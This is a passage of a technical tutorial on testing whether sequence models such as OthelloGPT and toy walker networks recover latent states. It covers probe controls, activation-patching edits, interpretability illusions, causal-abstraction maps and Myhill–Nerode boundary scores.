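The belief is thus a rescaled copy of the next-token probabilities. The final layer must encode the logarithms of those probabilities linearly for the unembedding, and over this range the logarithm is only moderately nonlinear. A network that predicted the next token well and kept no other information would probably show a recognisable fractal too.

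The exclusive-or process from the previous section, Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), doesn't have this defect, so its R² of 0.95 for belief distances, against 0.31 for next-token distances, is the more informative result. For Mess3, both correlations were high, as the formula implies.

For RRXOR, the regression failed on each layer by itself, including the last, and worked only when Shai and colleagues concatenated the activations of all layers. The architecture explains part of this. Each attention layer reads other positions from the layer below, so only the unembedding uses the last layer's output, and distinctions that don't affect the next token can disappear before then. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves a more general result: for some data, a model that predicts the next token, or several tokens at once, can have an output head whose input is not a belief state. Why no earlier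 layer held the full belief is less clear. Shai and colleagues interpret this as the belief being spread across the layers. Testing only the last layer, or each layer separately, would have given a false negative.

Joining the layers also makes the probe larger, with at least 256 inputs per sequence. There are at most 2,046 binary sequences of up to ten tokens, so some of the fit could be due to chance. But the regression error fell as the RRXOR network's loss fell, while the number of inputs stayed the same throughout training. The result wasn't guaranteed either, because the hand-built RRXOR network predicts perfectly without representing the belief linearly.

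### What the probe can learn by itself

Hewitt and Liang devised a way to measure how much of a score belongs to the probe. Their probes read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison they made a control task, which assigns every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeps it fixed wherever the word occurs. The network can't have learned these tags, so a probe that scores well must have memorised them. They define

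$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

These probes score almost the same on the real task, but on the control task the large nonlinear probe memorised an arbitrary tag for nearly every word. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units lowered real accuracy by only 0.1 points and nearly quadrupled selectivity. Dropout, a popular remedy that randomly switches off units during training, did not help. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps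 because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

A latent-state probe needs a different control because the walker has only three tokens, and any probe can memorise three labels. One could instead assign a random position from 1 to 5 to each of the 81 possible four-token endings. If a probe predicts those labels well, it could also be predicting the real position by memorising which recent tokens go with which position.

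*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks of this kind don't resemble the real task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solver only memorises. The same problem applies to latent states, because a nonlinear probe that computes part of the transition rule itself would do well on the real task and badly on random labels, and so look highly selective. High selectivity therefore doesn't rule out that the probe is doing some of the computation, though low selectivity is still a good reason for suspicion. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) suggests replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure reflects how hard the probe is to learn as well as its final accuracy, and it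 needs less tuning.

### What an untrained network already contains

Random weights transform the input but usually preserve its information. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a linear probe can read almost any smooth function of the input from a wide enough random network. In the paper's simulation, two latent numbers passed through a fixed random transformation and then through a small network. At a width of about 100, a linear probe read the latents from the untrained network almost perfectly.

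They suggest running the regression backwards as well, to find how much of the activations' variance the latents $z$ explain:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert a - (Vz + \mu)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert a - \mathbb{E}a\rVert^2},$$

with $V$ and $\mu$ from the best linear fit. For the random network this levelled off near 0.2. At a width of 1,024, a trained network reached 0.78, or 0.99 when the training also penalised large weights, though the forward probe scored 1.000 in both cases. The reverse score tests for something stricter than recovery, however. A transformer needs to keep recent tokens and other material alongside the state, and nothing in the definition requires the state to take up most of the space.

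For some sequence processes, such as the walk, a linear probe could read the state from an untrained network. The walker's position depends only on how many R's and L's have come so far. In a transformer with small random weights, attention is close to a plain average over the tokens so far, and that average contains the proportions of R and L. Among sequences of the same length, the position is a linear function of these proportions. Othello is different because no average of the moves gives the flips, and both linear and nonlinear probes had error rates above 25 per cent on Li and colleagues' untrained network.

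The control is to run an untrained copy of the same architecture through the same pipeline and report the difference between the two results. Shuffling the labels is not a substitute, because it removes any link between activations and states, including the link that is present even when the weights are random.

### Histories and wrong processes

A related control fits the same probe to the last one, two or four tokens instead of the activations, then measures how much the activations add beyond those tokens. On X's four-state processes they added nothing, so the probe could not show whether the network had computed beliefs. A process with a longer memory would have been a better choice.

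A harder control is a second network trained on the wrong process. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary text while pushing its activations in one of eight directions at each token. The active direction was the latent state, which stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring of eight. Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer on 400,000 of the resulting documents. Because Jerpelea could compute the original model's token probabilities under each direction, the exact belief about the latent state could serve as a label.

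A linear probe on the student network reached an R² of 0.49 and identified the current state correctly 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for an ideal observer. A control student was trained without the ring, on documents in which the state jumped to any of the other seven with equal probability. On the ring documents, it still reached 0.41 and 52 per cent, so most of the score came from recognising what each direction does to the text. Only the remaining 0.08 in R² can reflect the transition rule. This gap vanished on the part of each document before the first switch, as expected, because the rule gives no information about the state there.

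Jerpelea found a measurement that separates the two students. It takes the average activation for each of the eight states and fits a circle through these averages in a given order. Of the 2,520 possible orders, the true one fitted best for the first student but ranked in the middle for the control. The averages had to come from tokens before the first switch, because after a switch, traces of the previous state pull each average towards its neighbours on the ring, and this alone would produce a circle.

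### Shuffled labels and position

Shuffling the labels is the most common control and the weakest. *Inside the Loop* (2026), a study of small transformers that follow a permutation for several steps, borrows Hewitt and Liang's term "selectivity" for a largely different measure, the gap between a probe's held-out accuracy on real labels and on shuffled ones. It calls a state decodable when this gap reaches 0.5. Hewitt and Liang give each word a fixed random tag, so a probe that memorises the tags does well on new sentences. When labels are shuffled example by example, the probe can't learn anything that applies to new data, so its accuracy falls to chance. The gap then measures accuracy above chance, which is worth reporting and catches some mistakes in the pipeline, but it can't show where the information came from.

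Position in the sequence is a more serious confound, because transformers encode it explicitly and many latent states correlate with it. If every Zero-One-Random sequence starts in the same state, a probe that reads only positions will score perfectly. The problem also occurs in large language models. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) probes one for which of its actions depend on which earlier ones, using customer-service tasks that nearly always run in the same order: find the user, fetch the order, change or cancel it. Probes are scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a true case above a false one; guessing scores 0.5. A probe on the activations scored 0.869, but a probe on five position features scored 0.792, and one on an untrained copy of the network scored 0.755. To account for position, the study uses conditional probing,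 which fits one probe to the position features and another to those features plus the activations, then reports the gain.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to the same purpose. Its probes predict whether an internal state will work when patched into another run, and early states work more often than late ones. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by detecting position. The other shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC on average for the two models, so they must have read more than position.

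### States that prediction doesn't need

These controls all guard against crediting the network with information it did not compute. Sometimes the network does compute the information but has no apparent use for it. A small forum study from 2026 tested the rule that a network's residual stream contains a feature if and only if predicting the next token requires it. The author trained small transformers, of 0.27 to 13 million parameters, on seven kinds of data, including Othello, Bach and flight records. For two of the seven, the author committed numerical predictions to a public repository before training. This is useful in probing because a researcher who can choose the layer, probe and threshold afterwards can usually find a success.

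The first locked prediction concerned paths through mazes. To choose the next step, a network needs the current cell and the goal but not the starting cell, so a probe for the starting cell should have scored at most 0.10 higher on the trained network than on an untrained one. The difference was 0.152 (0.20 against 0.05). The rule was then relaxed to allow for attention copying early tokens forward. The second test used web-server logs. The size of a session's first request is an input that attention could copy, and the probe could read it, as predicted (+0.168). The running count of large responses is not in any single token and seemed useless for predicting the next one, so the probe should not have been able to read it. But it could, at +0.29, and still at +0.22 after the strictest correction for position.

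The study is modest evidence. The author added the position correction after seeing the result, and used only their loss to check how well the maze and log networks fitted their data. A probe identified the starting cell only one time in five, so the cell is hardly represented clearly. Still, the rule failed on both datasets, which should make testers wary of arguing that a network won't represent a feature it doesn't need to predict the next token.

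Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain how such features arise. They split the training signal that shapes the activations at a given position into three parts:

$$\nabla L = \nabla L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla L_{\text{shared}} .$$

The direct part of the training signal comes from predicting the next token. The pre-cached part comes from predicting later tokens, because later positions attend to this one. The shared part arises because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a computation that helps at some positions runs at all of them. Whether the walker is at position 2 or 3 doesn't affect the next token, but it does affect the one after that, so the pre-cached and shared parts can both train the model to distinguish the two positions.

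They tested this on Othello by retraining a network step for step and adding up how far each part had pushed it towards its final representation of each square. For squares that did not affect the next legal moves, the direct part's contribution was indistinguishable from zero (a 95 per cent interval of −4.7 to 2.7), while the shared part (2.9 to 9.9) and the pre-cached part (0.6 to 3.1) were positive. Probes could read these squares, but less well than the squares that did affect the next moves, and the gap widened in deeper layers. An average over the whole board hides this difference. A tester should separately score the distinctions that the next token doesn't depend on, because these distinguish the full state from the next-token partition.

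### Present but perhaps unused

A tester can conclude that training put information about the latent state into the activations, in a form that this probe can read, if the probe passes all these controls: it uses the right labels, it outperforms probes on an untrained network, on the token history and on a network trained on the wrong process, and its score holds up after correcting for position. Passing them does not establish whether the network's predictions depend on that information.

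Even the directions that the probe has found may be the wrong ones. Emneby and colleagues trace the inert Mess3 probe from the first section to the way least squares assigns weights. Take a direction $v$ along which the activations vary independently of the others. The weight it gets for a target $f$ is

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(v, f)}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance along $v$, $n$ is the number of samples and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. Plain regression sets $\lambda$ to zero, so a direction with hardly any variance gets an enormous weight if it has the slightest correlation with the target. On Mess3, one direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, small enough to be rounding error, carried 91.5 per cent of the probe's squared weight. Held-out data gave no warning. The plain probe's held-out error was about a tenth of that of the penalised probe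 whose directions the network did use. A penalty is therefore sensible, but accuracy can't show how large to make it.

Othello networks show the same gap between what a probe can read and what the network uses. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which their probes had all 64 squares right with the first layer at which the network's top-ranked moves were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the probes' first fully correct board, and this grew more common towards the end. With few empty squares left, a shortcut may be enough to find legal moves. The clearest example of the gap is the smallest network that Hazineh and colleagues trained, with one layer and one attention head. It makes legal moves about 95 per cent of the time, and a linear probe reads the board from it about as well as from the first layer of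 the full-sized network. But when they altered the board in the activations of their one-layer networks, the predicted moves didn't change to match.

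## Changing the internal state and checking the predictions

A probe could read the board state from the activations of Hazineh and colleagues' one-layer Othello networks, but only changing that encoded state showed that the predicted moves didn't depend on it.

### Writing down the prediction first

The tester first picks a layer, a position in the sequence and often a single direction in the activations there. The tester should then write down a prediction before making the edit. Suppose a network has read R, so the five-position walker is at position 2, and the tester plans to change the encoded position to 1. From position 1 the process never produces L, and it produces S and R with probability 1/2 each. Without the edit, a good network gives all three tokens probability 1/3, which is 0.41 nats of KL divergence from the predicted distribution. A successful edit should bring the divergence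 close to zero.

Two further edits test whether the effect is specific. The first writes a wrong state. If the tester writes position 5, R should become illegal, which moves the predictions further from the position 1 target than they were at the start (about 2 nats, if the network still gives R a 1 per cent chance). The second is a random edit of the same length, which shows how much an arbitrary disturbance changes the predictions. It is the weaker control because a random direction barely overlaps with any direction of interest. In the Othello network's 512 dimensions, the typical cosine between two random directions is about 0.04.

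*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) used neither control. Zhang took a transformer that predicts frames of the Atari game Breakout and pushed its activations along probe directions for the ball and the paddle. Larger pushes changed the predictions more, with a correlation of about 0.97, and Zhang concluded that the network uses these directions. But larger pushes in almost any direction would change the predictions more. The experiment also measured only the size of the change, not whether the predicted ball moved the way the push implied. Comparing the directions gives better evidence. At equal size, pushes along the paddle direction had about 16 times the effect of pushes along the ball directions (0.033 against 0.002), so the network is clearly more sensitive to the paddle direction. But without random pushes, we can't tell whether 0.002 is more than noise.

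### Three ways to edit

The simplest edit moves the activations along a probe direction and changes nothing else at the site: $a' = a + \alpha w$, where $w$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the step size. But any fault in the probe also affects the edit. For example, editing along the directions of Emneby and colleagues' inert Mess3 probe would give a false negative. The tester also has to choose $\alpha$, and trying enough values may turn up one that works by luck.

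A second method replaces the current activations with the average activations over many sequences that end in the target state. This also erases whatever else the network stored there, such as the latest token, and the average may not resemble any real activation. In Othello, averaging over black's and white's turns would blur the information about who moves next. A gentler version leaves the current activations in place and adds the difference between the target state's average and the current state's average. For a label with two values, this difference is proportional to the covariance between activation and label, so it avoids the regression probe's division by variance, which made the Mess3 probe misleading.

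The third method transplants activations from another real sequence. The tester runs the network on a donor sequence A, stores the activations at the site and writes them into a run on sequence B. Researchers call this activation patching or an interchange intervention. They can also transplant only the part along a unit vector $v$:

$$a_B' = a_B + (v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B)\,v .$$

A complete transplant uses activations that the network produced itself, but it also copies everything else the donor run stored there. The tester should therefore choose sequences that are otherwise similar, such as S S S S and R S S S, which have the same length and last three tokens but lead to positions 1 and 2. A donor in the same state gives a further control. R R L and S R S both lead to position 2, so swapping their activations should not change the predictions.

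Replacing the last layer's entire output at the current position with the output from another sequence always reproduces that sequence's next-token predictions, because the unembedding reads only that output. This happens whether or not the network represents any state, so the edit has to come early enough that later layers still have to compute the prediction from the state.

### Editing the Othello board

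The best-known interventions are on the Othello network of Li and colleagues. They used their nonlinear black/white probe, which has no single direction to push along, so they adjusted the activations $x$ by gradient descent until the probe read the altered board $B'$:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x},$$

where $p(x)$ is the probe's output and $\mathcal{L}$ its loss. The network and the probe stayed frozen. Each test case consisted of a partial game, one square and a new state for that square, and the edit touched only the activations at the latest move. In 1,000 cases the altered board could arise in legal play, and in another 1,000 it could not.

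They scored each case by taking the network's *N* top-ranked moves, where *N* is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counting the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves they missed. Nanda and colleagues later repeated the test with a much simpler edit, adding the linear probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream. In the table, "before" is the unedited network's score against the altered board.

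| Edit | Mean errors before | Mean errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, change a disc's owner | 2.723 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Nanda and colleagues, second half of the game | 1.988 | 0.112 |
| Nanda and colleagues, remove the "just flipped" mark | 1.686 | 0.486 |

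The remaining errors are rarer than the averages may suggest. Li and colleagues compare *N* predicted moves with *N* legal ones, so each illegal move predicted also leaves out a legal one and counts as two errors. A mean of 0.12 errors therefore implies that at most 6 per cent of the edits led to any mistake.

Li and colleagues used the unedited network as their baseline, not a random edit. That matters less here than in the Atari experiment, because a good score requires a particular set of moves, and an edit that merely damaged the network would be very unlikely to produce them. In a further experiment, which came close to a wrong-state control, they changed each square in turn and recorded the effect on the network's top-ranked move. In the network trained on random legal games, the squares with large effects were precisely the ones that made the move legal. In a second network, trained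 on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as expected if strong players choose their moves for reasons beyond legality.

The unreachable boards are the most demanding part of the test because no training game led to them, so the network can't have memorised their legal moves. Its later layers must work out those moves from the individual squares, using something close to the rules of the game.

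Editing a single layer was often not enough. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the disc on C4 in the fifth layer, but a probe on the next layer showed the old colour again. The change persisted only after repeated edits, probably because later layers also draw on the activations at earlier moves, which still hold information about the original board. Editing the last five layers, starting at the fourth, worked best. Starting earlier disturbed layers that didn't yet have a reliable board, and starting much later left too little computation to turn the new board into moves. An edit can also change squares the tester meant to leave alone. Li and colleagues tried penalising such changes but found no clear benefit, so it is worth probing the entire board again after each edit.

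Nanda and colleagues' edits worked almost as well in the second half of the game, so the network still uses the board there. That half had looked like a possible exception because the network may use shortcuts in it.

Hazineh and colleagues used a different target, the network's own response to a real game. Where two moves were possible, they played one, edited the network's internal board to match the position after the other, and compared the resulting scores with those the network gave when the other move was actually played. Over 50 games, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, although probes are close to their most accurate there. The network has presumably finished using the board by then. A tester who had picked the layer by probe accuracy would have concluded that the board plays no part in the predictions.

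### Pathways that the network doesn't normally use

An edit can produce exactly the predicted output by a route that plays no part in the network's ordinary computation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network to show how. It copies a number $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden units:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 .$$

The signal travels through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ also holds $x$, but the output doesn't read it. The output does read $h_2$, but that unit is always zero. Now transplant from a run with input $x'$ along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, which doesn't involve $h_3$ at all. The hidden units become

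$$h' = \left(\tfrac{x + x'}{2},\; \tfrac{x' - x}{2},\; x\right),$$

and the output is $(x' - x) + x = x'$, just as if the tester had changed the input. The disconnected unit $h_1$ supplies the difference between the two runs, and the edit writes it into the dormant unit $h_2$, where it affects the output.

Makelov and colleagues then found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. The model does this by keeping track of whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers used distributed alignment search to look for a direction carrying this information. The method trains a direction so that transplants along it change the output as intended. They searched the hidden units of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in layer 8, which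 earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task, and, separately, the residual stream just after that layer.

In the table, "effect" is the loss of preference for the right name, as a percentage of the original preference. At 100 per cent, the model has no preference left on average.

| Transplant | MLP: effect | MLP: answers flipped | Residual stream: effect | Residual stream: answers flipped |
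|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| All activations at the site | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

An MLP of this size has 3,072 hidden units but writes into only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations can't affect anything downstream. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the MLP direction that lay in those dimensions, most of its effect disappeared. Transplanting the whole MLP activation made the model slightly *more* confident of the right name. The residual-stream direction passed both checks.

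Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". Several of them had developed distributed alignment search, and they regard such directions as a normal result of networks spreading information over many units. They point out that $h_3$, the unit that carries the signal in the tiny network, also fails the test. Removing the disconnected part of its direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and an edit with this vector has only 20 per cent of the original effect.

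That figure depends on using a vector shorter than unit length, but Makelov and colleagues' transplant formula requires unit length. With a unit vector, the edit turns the hidden units into $(x, \tfrac{2d}{5}, x + \tfrac{d}{5})$, where $d = x' - x$, and the output is $x'$, the full effect. The illusory direction passes in the same way, because its connected part lies along the same line. At either length, the test can't separate the two directions in the example meant to illustrate it.

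Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. A large change in preference can leave every answer the same, and they think an edit that flips 4.2 per cent of answers has found nothing. Makelov and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by noting that several components often share a signal, so one that accounts for nearly half the preference is important. The two groups' measurements hardly differ. Wu and colleagues' own search flipped 70 per cent of answers when run in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP.

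Another of Makelov and colleagues' results seems the most important for the question of recovery. They replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and could still find a direction in its activations with an even stronger effect. An edit that works through random weights can't be evidence of what training put into them. They advise editing the residual stream, because everything a layer contributes at a position has to pass through it. It also makes sense to transplant the whole site as a comparison, and to be suspicious if only the chosen direction works. The Othello edits were in the residual stream, so this objection has less force against them.

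### Activations outside the normal range

In the tiny network, the edit set $h_2$ to a value that no input could give it. Edits to large models sometimes go much further. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses an experiment on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, in which researchers held a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the model actively uses the feature to generate its output. The experiment does show that the later layers respond to the feature, but ordinary text never activates it nearly that strongly, so the response may be a poor guide to what the feature does at normal levels.

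Edits to activations can't realistically avoid producing unusual ones altogether. Every real activation in the tiny network lies on the line through $(1, 0, 1)$, so even a transplant along the genuine unit $h_3$ gives $(x, 0, x')$, which no input produces. Almost any edit to part of the activations has this problem. A transplant of the whole site can also produce an unusual combination, because the activations at the other positions still come from the original sequence.

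The tester can at least limit the size of the edit. To write position 5 into the walker's network, a sensible edit moves the activation along the chosen direction only as far as the average value for real position 5 sequences. Repeating the test with edits half and twice that size shows how much the results depend on this choice. A detailed prediction also helps. Li and colleagues' unreachable boards necessarily put the network in an unfamiliar state, but it nearly always listed exactly the legal moves for those boards, which a network merely disrupted by the edit would be unlikely to do.

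### Maps that can match almost any process

Causal abstraction is the formal theory behind transplants. In this theory, an algorithm describes a network if the network's activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that corresponding interventions on both have matching results. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of transplants after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm does after the corresponding change. Distributed alignment search uses only linear maps, but the theory also allows nonlinear ones.

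Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- For every output, each layer has some activation that would produce it.
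- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The trouble comes mainly from the second and third. If every input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently complex map can determine the input from the activation and compute the algorithm's variables itself. After a transplant, the reversed map can produce an activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires, even if the network doesn't contain the algorithm.

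In experiments, the maps also matched networks that couldn't do the task, which the theorem doesn't cover. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the task with the two names. With a nonlinear reversible network as the map, they reached 100 per cent accuracy on models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained. These scores are from held-out examples, so the maps had not just memorised their training data.

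The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a reasonable amount of data. In a smaller experiment with a network that compares pairs of inputs, one candidate algorithm scored near 50 per cent even with a nonlinear map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map being too small. Still, a high score means little unless the same kind of map fails where it should. A tester can check this by fitting such a map to an untrained copy of the network and to a rival process, such as a walker with a scrambled transition table.

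Li and colleagues also used a nonlinear function to edit Othello boards, but they trained it only to read the board from activations. Training didn't use the network's moves after an edit, so the probe could not have learned to steer them. Distributed alignment search and the maps of Sutter and colleagues, by contrast, are trained on the network's outputs after an edit. When a map is trained to make interventions succeed, their success needs much stricter controls.

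### A usable state with a faulty update rule

All these edits overwrite the state after the network has computed it, so they test how the network uses the state to make a prediction, but not how it computed the state. A network could therefore pass with a usable board but a faulty method of updating it.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin et al., 2024) examined how a network trained on Othello games computes the state of the board. One neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who just moved if that move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule doesn't check who owned B4 and C4, so it sometimes applies when it shouldn't. Later layers then correct the board, but the network needs more layers to reach the right answer. Across many games, the network's estimate for a square often rose and fell from layer to layer, as one would expect if it combined many rough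 rules that sometimes conflict. Other neurons responded mainly to the move number, which helps predict legal moves because corners and edges are rarely legal early in the game.

They concluded that the network most likely computes the board using many independent local rules, although they couldn't rule out that it also uses a compact algorithm. A comment on their report explains why a transformer might have little choice. Determining which discs a move flips requires knowing the board before the move. The network finishes computing that board only in its later layers, and the earlier layers can't read the later layers' output when they process the next move. The network therefore can't simply update the last board, as one would when following the rules of the game.

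The next stage, in which the model gets from the board to legal moves, also looks like a patchwork. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that each detect a group of these patterns almost perfectly. In layers 3 to 6 (counting from 0), switching off one of these neurons reduced the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5 per cent on average and changed that of other squares by only 0.03 per cent.

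In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree for every neuron, at most four questions deep, to predict its activation from the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing such neurons with their trees left the network's accuracy high, whereas fixing them at their average activations reduced it sharply.

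For each square, Singh and colleagues also picked two patterns that make a move there legal, then switched off the neurons linked to one and used the other as a control. For the 48 squares outside the central block, the move's probability fell to below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of positions with the targeted pattern, but in only 0.76 per cent of positions with the control pattern. The neurons clearly contribute to the patterns that their trees describe. But in more than nine out of ten positions with the targeted pattern, the move kept at least 1 per cent of its original probability, so the network must have other ways to find it.

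This is better evidence that the network uses local rules to choose moves than that it uses them to update the board, because the neurons that the trees describe best are in the layers that choose moves. Singh and colleagues also cite work from 2025 that found broader circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move, which local rules don't fit. The bag of heuristics is therefore a plausible account of part of the network, but it hasn't been shown to describe all of it.

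Local rules don't rule out recovery either. If together they always gave the right board, the outputs would match the process exactly. But rules that are only usually right may fail together on some rare arrangement of discs. Lin and colleagues suggest that this could explain the network's rare illegal moves. The board edits wouldn't reveal such a failure, because they supply the correct board.

### Following an edit over later tokens

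To test the update rule, the tester can edit the state once, feed the network more tokens and keep comparing its predictions with those of the process. Suppose the walker's network represents position 2 and the tester changes this to position 5, then feeds it L and R. The table shows which next tokens the process allows and which ones two flawed networks would allow. In one network, the edit affects the current prediction but is lost at the next token. The other network keeps the edit but has a faulty update rule, under which L leads from position 5 to 3 instead of 4.

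| Tokens fed after the edit | Process | Edit lost | Faulty rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | L, S | L, S | L, S |
| L | L, S, R | S, R | L, S, R |
| L R | L, S | L, S, R | L, S, R |

All three would pass a test that stops at the first prediction, as the Othello edits did. The lost edit shows up after one token, but the faulty rule takes two to show up because positions 3 and 4 allow the same next tokens. In a walk this short, the fault would occur so often that it would also raise the ordinary loss. In Othello, a rule that fails on one rare arrangement might not raise it.

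The walker has only 13 legal moves, counting each position separately, so the tester can check them all. For each move, the tester writes the starting position into the network's internal state, feeds in the token and then uses the continuations L, R, L L and R R to identify the resulting position. That makes 52 comparisons. Repeating them after sequences of different lengths guards against a network that relies on the step number. The tester should also run the wrong-state and random edits through the same sequence of tokens, because an arbitrary edit may give a correct first prediction by chance but is unlikely to keep giving correct ones.

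This test works well for recurrent networks, but a lost edit is harder to interpret in a transformer. A transformer might recount the R's and L's at every token from earlier positions that the edit never touched. The edit would then disappear even if the transformer predicted real sequences perfectly and its update rule was in that sense correct. The Othello network restored an edited disc within a single layer, so an edit there might well not survive the next move. A lost edit is therefore evidence against the claim that the network updates a stored state, but not against the claim that its outputs match the process.

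The obvious fixes undermine the test. If the tester writes in the correct state again after each token, the tester is updating the state, not the network. If the tester transplants the activations at every earlier position and in every layer, the network continues the donor sequence, and the result shows no more than its ordinary outputs would. Transplanting every earlier position in just one layer falls between the two. The layers above then work from the donor's activations while the layers below still process the original tokens, and repeating this at each layer shows where in the network later predictions start to depend on the transplanted state.

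## Testing whether equal states receive equal continuations

A tester can also check for recovery without examining the network's internals. Two sequences that lead to the same state of a process allow the same continuations, and by the Myhill–Nerode theorem, two that lead to different states have at least one continuation that is allowed after only one of them. Vafa and colleagues based two scores, compression and distinction, on these facts. Computing them requires only the model's probabilities and a program that implements the rules of the process.

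### How the two comparisons work

A model accepts a continuation after a given sequence if it gives each token in it a probability above the chosen threshold. The compression score compares sequences that reach the same state:

1. Pick a state at random, and two different sequences $s_1$ and $s_2$ that lead to it.
2. Sample 30 complete continuations from the model after $s_1$, using only tokens it accepts.
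3. Run each continuation after $s_2$ and check whether the model still accepts every token.
4. Give the pair a 1 if everything passes and a 0 if a single token fails, then average over many states.

The distinction score compares sequences that reach different states:

1. Pick two different states $q_1$ and $q_2$, and sequences $s_1$ and $s_2$ that lead to them.
2. Use the rules to list the short continuations that are legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, and count how many the model accepts after $s_1$ and refuses after $s_2$.
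3. Sample continuations from the model after $s_1$, cut each one off at the first token that the model refuses after $s_2$, and check whether the process separates the two states in the same way.

### Boundary, recall and precision

Most continuations are useless for the distinction score because they are legal from both states. Of those that are legal from only one, many just add tokens to a shorter continuation that already separates the states. Vafa and colleagues therefore keep only the shortest ones, and call them the Myhill–Nerode boundary:

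$$B^W = \{x_1\dots x_k \in D^W \;:\; x_1\dots x_j \in L^W(q_1)\cap L^W(q_2) \text{ for all } j<k\}.$$

Here $D^W$ is the set of all continuations that are legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, and $L^W(q)$, as before, is the set that are legal from state $q$. A boundary continuation is therefore legal from $q_1$ all the way through and becomes illegal from $q_2$ only at its last token. The model has a boundary of its own, $B^m$, with the same definition except that $L^m(s_1)$ and $L^m(s_2)$, the continuations it accepts, replace the legal ones. Likewise, $D^m$ holds everything that it accepts after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. Boundary recall is the share of the true boundary that the model gets right,

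$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B^W \cap D^m|}{|B^W|},$$

and boundary precision is the share of the model's own boundary that is correct,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|B^m \cap D^W|}{|B^m|}.$$

When both sequences lead to the same state, the true boundary is empty and recall is undefined, so the compression score measures precision. It is 0 if the model's boundary contains anything, and Vafa and colleagues define it as 1 if that boundary is empty.

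Both formulas exclude continuations that are legal from both states. This is why the uniform model of cumulative Connect-4 has a recall of 0 for every pair of different boards, even though its next moves are legal in over 99 per cent of states.

### The scores on the walker

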